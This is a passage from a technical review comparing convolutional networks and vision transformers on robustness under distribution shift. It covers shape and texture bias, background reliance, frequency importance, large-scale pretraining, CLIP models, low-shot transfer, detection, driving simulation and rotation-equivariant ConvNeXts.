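|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 48.39 | 100 | 7.00 | 31.09 |
| BiT R152x4 | 48.19 | 100 | 5.83 | 37.19 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.29 | 99.94 | 3.53 | 30.63 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 48.20 | 99.89 | 3.56 | 35.16 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 48.75 | 99.69 | 2.93 | 36.95 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.59 | 99.79 | 4.34 | 30.78 |
| ViT-L/16 | 52.79 | 95.66 | 4.00 | 47.19 |
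| Swin-B | 48.75 | 99.64 | 4.47 | 26.95 |
| Swin-L | 48.69 | 99.74 | 4.52 | 30.08 |

Nearly all of the networks, with or without attention, ignored the photograph. Only ViT-L/16 deviated, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose a network follows the photograph on a share *q* of the images and the digit on the rest, and that a random half agrees with the right answer half of the time. Then

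accuracy with a random digit = q + (1 − q)/2

accuracy with a random photograph = (1 − q) + q/2

The two results give *q* values of about 6% and 9% for ViT-L/16. The result with a random photograph gives less than 1% for every other network in the table. ViT-L/16 therefore used the photograph a little, but it too relied on the digit for more than 90% of the images.

Pinto and colleagues also examined the attention of ViT-B/16. It had no particular focus in the first layer and concentrated around the digit in later layers. The network had access to the photograph throughout, but nothing in its training rewarded using that harder half of the image.

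This is a fair argument against the view that access to the whole image is enough to make a network learn richer features. It is not evidence about texture, because a digit is a shape. The task is also artificial, since no single cue predicts the class perfectly in real photographs.

### Backgrounds and cue conflicts in the same networks

Pinto and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds with ImageNet-9, a dataset in which objects from ImageNet photographs appear on other backgrounds. In one version the new background comes from an image of the same class, and in another it comes from an image of a randomly chosen different class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Because both versions contain pasted objects, this difference excludes most of the effect of the pasting.

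All three ConvNeXts lose fewer points than any of the transformers when the background becomes misleading. ConvNeXt-B loses 3.5 points, compared with 4.3 for ViT-B/16 and 4.5 for Swin-B. These differences are too small to prove that CNNs rely less on backgrounds, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if attention reduced that reliance. The smallest BiT loses the most, at 7 points, so someone who compared transformers only with a small ResNet would have concluded that attention helps.

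Pinto and colleagues report accuracy on cue-conflict images, counting an answer as correct if it matches the shape's class. This measure is stricter than shape bias because answers that match neither the shape nor the texture count as mistakes. ViT-L/16 scores 47%, 10 points more than the slightly larger ConvNeXt-XL, which is the best result for attention in these tests. The two Swins score 4 and 5 points lower than the ConvNeXts of the same size.

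Swin's early layers attend only within small windows, so its result wouldn't count against the explanation if shape bias requires global attention. ViT-B/16 has global attention in every layer, and its shape bias is about the same as ConvNeXt-B's, but that ViT checkpoint is unusually weak. The better-trained ViT-B that Vishniakov and colleagues tested had more shape bias than ConvNeXt-B. These results suggest that plain ViTs with good supervised training use shape more than ConvNeXts do, but that attention alone doesn't guarantee it.

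### Coarse and fine detail

A different approach is to ask whether networks use coarse or fine detail. In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) divided the spatial frequencies of images into 8 bands. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. They filtered the images to keep each of the 256 possible combinations of bands in turn, and measured how well the trained networks could still predict the label.

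The importance of band *i* is its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much the band helps when one adds it to the others:

ψᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (8 · C(7, |S|))

The sum runs over all sets *S* of the other seven bands. The value *v*(*S*) is the network's average log-probability for the right class when the input contains only the bands in *S*, minus that average when the input contains no bands. C(7, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size, so each set size has the same total weight.

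The researchers plotted these importance profiles in two dimensions and found that three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-T) clustered together. They concluded that transformers tend to use more robust features than CNNs, meaning lower frequencies. The result is also a chapter of Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025).

Luo and colleagues tested only three transformers, and the CNNs they list range from AlexNet to EfficientNet but do not include ConvNeXt. EfficientNet was about as robust as the transformers by the study's score. Luo and colleagues describe the networks only as pretrained on ImageNet and do not match or report the training recipes.

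In another experiment in the same article, Luo and colleagues trained three CNNs on a smaller dataset and gave random labels to between 20% and 100% of the images. The more random labels there were, the more evenly the networks used the frequency bands. Training can therefore change a network's profile without changing its architecture, and the cluster of transformers could partly reflect their training recipes.

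The link to natural shift is also missing. Luo and colleagues call low frequencies robust because natural images have most of their energy there, while white noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so noise masks fine detail first. They checked their score against corruptions and adversarial attacks, and weighted the frequency bands to maximize its correlation with robustness. A line drawing instead removes most of the shading and keeps the outlines, so a network that relies on low frequencies might have no advantage on it.

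### Whether the features help under natural shift

The checkpoints that Pinto and colleagues tested for texture also have scores on the natural test sets. ViT-L/16 and Swin-B are within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet, but ViT-L/16 is 20 points more accurate on cue-conflict images. If using shape helps under natural shift, ViT-L/16 should do clearly better than Swin-B on the natural test sets.

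The next table shows ViT-L/16's lead over Swin-B in percentage points. The adjusted figures correct for Swin-B's slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, using the rate at which scores rise from Swin-B to Swin-L.

| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured lead | −2.6 | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Adjusted lead | +0.3 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 |

ViT-L/16 gains nothing on the two sets of photographs and 2 to 3 points on artworks and sketches, where shape should matter most because the usual textures are missing. But ViT-L/16 has more than three times as many parameters as Swin-B, which could also explain a gain of this size.

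ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are closer in size, and they don't show the same pattern. ConvNeXt-L is 5 points more accurate on cue-conflict images, but its small leads on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are no larger than expected from its higher ImageNet accuracy. Swin-L does slightly better on ImageNet-A.

Vishniakov and colleagues found something similar when they compared a base-size ViT and ConvNeXt, both trained with supervision and equally accurate on ImageNet. The ViT had 6.5 points more shape bias, but the two models had about the same average accuracy across the robustness test sets.

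Their results on ImageNet-X are more specific, because its labels cover unusual textures and blocked objects in real photographs. Unusual texture raised the error rate more than any other factor for all four networks they tested. The supervised ViT and ConvNeXt had similar error ratios for texture and for objects blocked by other objects. They differed noticeably on only two of the 16 factors, style and objects blocked by people. The ViT's greater shape bias therefore brought no clear benefit on objects with unusual textures, and the very large gap in the black-square test did not appear when one real object hid another. However, these images come from ImageNet's own validation set, so they test difficult cases but not a change in where the images come from.

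CLIP training raises both shape bias and accuracy on drawings, which is consistent with shape bias improving that accuracy. But its web images may include many drawings, and training on them could raise both without either causing the other.

The only experiments here that deliberately raised shape bias measured error on synthetic corruptions, not natural shifts. Naseer and colleagues found a corruption error of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 77.3 for one trained on stylized images, so the shape-biased version was no more robust. For DeiT-S the error rose from 54.6 to 84.0, but the model trained on stylized images also trained without augmentation and was much less accurate on ordinary images.

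## Whether the result holds for larger pretraining and other tasks

Most of the comparisons so far used networks trained on ImageNet or ImageNet-21k to name one object per image. Many people now start from networks pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of images and use them for other tasks, such as finding every car in a street scene. Modern CNNs and transformers could differ more in those settings than they do on ImageNet's shifted test sets.

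### Billions of pretraining images

With very large pretraining, CNNs still match transformers on ordinary images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets, a family of CNNs from 2021, on JFT-4B, a set of about 4 billion labelled images. Their largest network took about 110,000 core-hours to pretrain on TPU-v4, a Google chip, and scored 90.3% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. ViT-g/14, a transformer pretrained on a similar set of 3 billion images, had scored 90.2%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that pretraining it would take 120,000 core-hours on the same chip.

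The two networks match in computation only on that chip, for which the NFNets were optimized. On the older TPU-v3, the NFNet would need about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", apparently omitting the thousands), while ViT-g/14 used 210,000.

Smith and colleagues did not test their networks under any distribution shift. Networks with equal ImageNet accuracy probably score about the same on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy closely tracks ImageNet accuracy. But they can differ on other test sets, as BiT R152x4 and ViT-L/16 did on ImageNet-A after pretraining on JFT-300M.

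Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023), in *Battle of the Backbones*, did measure natural shift, on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. These tests were part of a comparison of released networks on many tasks, with more than 1,500 training runs. To combine scores from different tasks, they converted each score *x* to

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the networks on that task. Over all tasks, with and without shift, the best networks were ConvNeXt-B and SwinV2-B, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels, and a base-size ViT trained with CLIP. One is a CNN and two are transformers, so this ranking gives no sign that robustness requires attention.

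Goldblum and colleagues gave every network the same size of hyperparameter search when adapting it to a new task, but they could not give all the networks the same pretraining. Their z-scores also don't adjust for ordinary accuracy, so a high rank isn't evidence of effective robustness. They found that ViTs depend more than CNNs on the amount of pretraining data and the number of parameters. This is consistent with ViTs having to learn what is built into CNNs.

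The ConvNeXts released with *DINOv3* (2025) are better evidence about training than about architecture, because the researchers trained them to imitate a larger ViT, which has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained without labels. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection in Edge AI Sensing* (2026), which uses these ConvNeXts, reports that they have 29 to 198 million parameters and that the pretraining set contained about 1.7 billion images.

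On ordinary images 256 pixels wide, the new ConvNeXts were slightly less accurate than the original ones, which were trained on ImageNet-21k with labels, but they were clearly more accurate on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet at every size. The original ConvNeXts did much worse at 512 pixels, so the comparison at 256 is fairer.

Both groups of networks are ConvNeXts, so architecture can't explain the gain. In Bai and colleagues' distillation experiment, by contrast, a ResNet-50 learned almost none of its transformer teacher's robustness. Their student saw only ImageNet images. The distilled ConvNeXts may have learned more because they had a much larger and more varied training set, a larger teacher or a newer architecture. We can't tell from this comparison whether a ViT of the same size would have learned more from the same teacher. The most closely matched comparison of a CNN and a transformer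 with web-scale pretraining is still the ConvNeXt and ViT trained on LAION-400M, which had similar average accuracy on the robustness tests.

### CLIP networks on altered images

A more recent comparison favours transformers. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested two ResNets and five ViTs that OpenAI had trained with CLIP on the same 400 million captioned images. The test images covered driving, food, industrial parts, medical scans, faces and satellite photographs. For each area, a language model picked suitable alterations from a fixed list, such as clouds for satellite photographs. Software then applied them to the images, so the shifts are synthetic.

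The ViTs made fewer mistakes on the altered images. Averaged over the six areas, their corruption error was between 0.87 and 1.21, where 1 is the error of a standard ViT-L/14. The ResNets' averages were 1.34 and 1.40. But the ViTs were also more accurate on the unaltered images, at 73% to 80% on average, compared with 68% and 69% for the ResNets.

In five cases, a ResNet and a ViT had clean accuracies within one percentage point of each other on the same kind of image. The table shows their clean accuracy in per cent and their corruption error, where lower is better.

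| Images | CNN | Transformer | Clean accuracy, CNN | Clean accuracy, ViT | Error, CNN | Error, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | 72 | 71 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| Satellite | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | 75 | 75 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Industrial parts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 65 | 65 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Industrial parts | ResNet-101 | ViT-L/14, QuickGELU | 77 | 78 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Faces | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 68 | 68 | 1.28 | 0.97 |

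The ViT has the lower error in four of the five pairs, so clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole advantage. However, the largest gap, 0.31 on faces, involves a ViT-L/14, which has several times as many parameters as either ResNet. In the other four pairs, the gap is at most 0.09. The comparison also includes no modern CNN.

The activation function made almost as much difference as the choice of architecture. ViT-L/14 had an average error of 0.87 with QuickGELU and 1.00 in the standard version, a difference of 0.13. The difference between ResNet-101 (1.34) and ViT-B/16 (1.18) was 0.16.

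Koddenbrock and colleagues also compared ALIGN, whose image network is a CNN, with SigLIP, which uses a ViT-B/16. They call ALIGN the weakest of the models they tested, but its average corruption error was lower than SigLIP's, at 1.62 against 1.80. ALIGN did worse on relative corruption error, but it was 8 points more accurate on clean images, so it had more accuracy to lose. The two models also differ in training data, so neither measure isolates the effect of architecture.

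### Few labelled images and other kinds of photograph

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) asked which pretrained networks are most robust when only a few thousand labelled images are available. They used three tasks: ImageNet with five of its shifted sets, animal photographs from camera traps in new places (iWildCam), and tumour slides from new hospitals (Camelyon). They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a classifier on its output.

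ViTs pretrained without labels generally beat ResNet-50s of similar size. One pair is fairly well matched, because both networks were pretrained on ImageNet with DINO, which teaches a network to produce matching features for different crops of an image. But the ViTs were usually more accurate before the shift too, so the result doesn't establish effective robustness. Singh and colleagues did not test ConvNeXt or any other modern CNN.

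Singh and colleagues found no single network that was best on all three tasks. The next table shows how much the results change with pretraining for one architecture, ViT-B/16. The figures are accuracies in per cent under shift, averaged over the three amounts of labelled data. MSN is another method of pretraining without labels. Singh and colleagues left the two supervised networks out of the ImageNet test because those networks had already trained on all the ImageNet labels or on ImageNet-21k.

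| Pretraining | ImageNet shifts | Camera traps | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DINO | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet, MSN | 22.8 | 19.7 | 78.8 |
| ImageNet, with labels | – | 18.6 | 83.2 |
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | – | 16.9 | 81.1 |
| CLIP, with a trained classifier | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| CLIP, using class names only | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |

CLIP is far ahead on the ImageNet shifts but behind on the other two tasks. Without a trained classifier, it does little better than guessing on the tumour slides, which have only two classes. On both of those tasks, pretraining on ImageNet-21k is also worse than supervised pretraining on ImageNet, although it adds many points on the shifted ImageNet sets. More pretraining data therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to an unrelated kind of shift.

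The camera-trap results are too close to rank the best networks. Four ViTs of different sizes, pretrained without labels by different methods, scored between 19.7% and 20.0%. The pretraining methods differed more on the tumour slides, where the same architecture, ViT-S/16, scored 85.1% with DINO and 75.7% with MSN. But the accuracy trend explains only half of the variance on the slides, so effective robustness isn't a reliable measure there.

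### Object detection and segmentation

Transformers also did better than convolutional networks in *A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers on Dense Prediction Tasks* (Jeeveswaran, Kathiresan and colleagues, 2022). The study tested object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object, and segmentation, in which it labels every pixel. The shift was natural, from training on everyday photographs (COCO) to testing on road scenes (BDD).

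The researchers built the systems on DeiTs and ResNets of similar size and added the same kind of output layers. For a given task, they trained all the networks with the same optimizer, augmentation and number of epochs. The table gives the networks' scores on COCO before any shift. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Network | Parameters in the segmentation system (millions) | Detection score | Segmentation score |
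|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 26.0 | 30.3 |
| DeiT-T | 11 | 38.2 | 35.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28 | 39.5 | 35.2 |
| DeiT-S | 28 | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 93 | 41.2 | 38.0 |
| DeiT-B | 100 | 45.9 | 41.2 |

At each size, the DeiT scored higher than the CNN on the road scenes in both tasks. It also scored higher on COCO each time, so part of that lead is expected. DeiT-T and ResNet-50 are a better comparison for segmentation because they score almost the same on COCO. DeiT-T still scored higher on the road scenes, with less than half as many parameters. This is some of the best evidence for transformers outside image classification, because the shift is natural and ordinary accuracy can't explain the lead.

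However, the networks were all trained with AdamW, which made a ResNet-50 worse in Bai and colleagues' experiments. They also started from ImageNet weights that others had trained with different recipes. Liu and colleagues published ConvNeXt in the same month as this study, January 2022, so the comparison shows that transformers beat older CNNs but not whether they beat modern ones.

Image size also affects the comparison in object detection. On COCO images larger than those used in training, the DeiT detectors lost accuracy faster than the CNN detectors, which overtook them. In segmentation, the DeiTs stayed ahead at every size tested.

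Jeeveswaran and colleagues suggest that transformers generalize better because training leads them to "flatter" solutions, where small changes to the weights do little harm. They added random noise to the weights, and the CNNs' scores fell faster. But this test depends on the scale of the weights. In a network with ReLU activations, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing any prediction. The same amount of noise would then do much more damage in the second layer. The CNNs' scores may therefore have fallen faster because the two kinds of network have weights of different sizes.

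### Driving in a simulator

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) compared networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. They trained the networks on 14 recorded drives through the countryside on dry summer days, then changed up to three conditions at once, such as the season, time of day or surroundings. The simulator generates its views from real recordings, so the shift is partly synthetic.

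In each test, a car had to drive for 200 steps, or just under 7 seconds, without leaving the road or crashing. Averaged over the changed conditions, a ViT succeeded in 57.2% of the tests and a CNN in 40.4%. The networks worked directly from the camera image, without a pretrained feature extractor. Both succeeded every time in the training conditions, so ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the gap, although a perfect score could hide differences between them.

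The two networks had the same training data, schedule and hyperparameters. Mallak and Maalouf also describe them as the same size, but they don't give parameter counts, and the ViT takes 2.4 times as long to process an image. The CNN may be a weak example of its kind. It beat a simple fully connected network by only 3.5 points, and it pools its features over the whole image before steering, which can discard information about where the road is.

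The gap almost disappeared when the networks received 16 frames instead of one. A ViT then succeeded in 49.2% of the tests, and a CNN with a recurrent layer, which carries information from frame to frame, succeeded in 47.0%. They took about the same time per decision. With three changed conditions, the CNN did better, with 39.4% against 36.9%. Both networks drove poorly even in the training conditions, where they succeeded in about 60% of the tests, much less than the single-frame networks. But the large advantage of the single-frame ViT clearly doesn't extend to every design.

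Pretrained features made a larger difference than the choice between the two single-frame networks. When Mallak and Maalouf fed a ViT with features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, its success rate rose to 84.0%, 86.4% and 88.5%. They did not give these features to a CNN, so we don't know whether it would have improved as much. The features also increase the time per decision, from 17 milliseconds to more than 2 seconds with BLIP-2.

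The choice of training drives also mattered. Mallak and Maalouf report that using 14 drives instead of 5 raised the score by 11.8 points, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets were from summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

### Built-in structure when data are scarce

In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) tested how much built-in structure, such as a CNN's translation equivariance, helps. They made ConvNeXt equivariant to quarter-turns as well, so rotating the image by 90 degrees rearranges the network's internal features in a fixed way.

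To do this, they split the features into four groups, one for each orientation, and applied the same kernel to them in four rotated versions. A further layer mixes the orientations:

y[r] = Σ W[(s − r) mod 4] · x[s]

Here *x*[*s*] is the input features for orientation *s*, *y*[*r*] is the output for orientation *r*, and the sum is over the four values of *s*. The weights depend only on the difference between the two orientations, just as a convolution's weights depend only on relative position. The network has 8 million parameters, compared with 50 million for the ordinary ConvNeXt.

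Hölzl and colleagues trained both versions from scratch on nine datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images. The rotation-equivariant version was more accurate on all nine, by 10.3 points on average. Its lead shrank as the number of training images *N* grew, roughly according to

lead = 52.74 − 9.72 · log₁₀(N)

This predicts a lead of about 14 points with 10,000 images, about 4 points with 100,000, and none with about 267,000. After both versions were pretrained on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt led by 2.8 points on average.

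The results under natural shift follow the same pattern. The table compares the rotation-equivariant version's lead, in percentage points, on ordinary validation images and on images from another source. Both versions were trained from scratch.

| Task | Shifted test set | Lead on ordinary images | Lead under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Tsinghua Dogs | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tumour slides | Camelyon17 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
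| Scenes | Places365 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The leads are about as large under shift as on ordinary images, so the built-in structure seems to have improved accuracy in general without clearly improving effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, the ordinary ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet, was ahead by 4.5 points. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts that the ordinary version would win with 1.3 million training images.

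The two versions differ in size, so the smaller one may also have done better because data were scarce. Hölzl and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that two rotation-based versions with the same number of parameters still differed by 5 points. But when they repeated the comparison with a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain from equivariance fell from 11.8 points to 4.8, so excess size may explain part of the original gain.

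They also added the same structure to a transformer, CvT-13, and its accuracy rose by 10.5 points on average. The gain again tended to be larger on small datasets, but this trend could be due to chance. Without the rotation structure, CvT-13 averaged 55.8% and ConvNeXt 57.3% over the nine datasets, so the choice between them mattered much less than adding the structure. CvT-13 uses convolutions to compute its queries, keys and values, so a plain ViT might have done worse with so little data.
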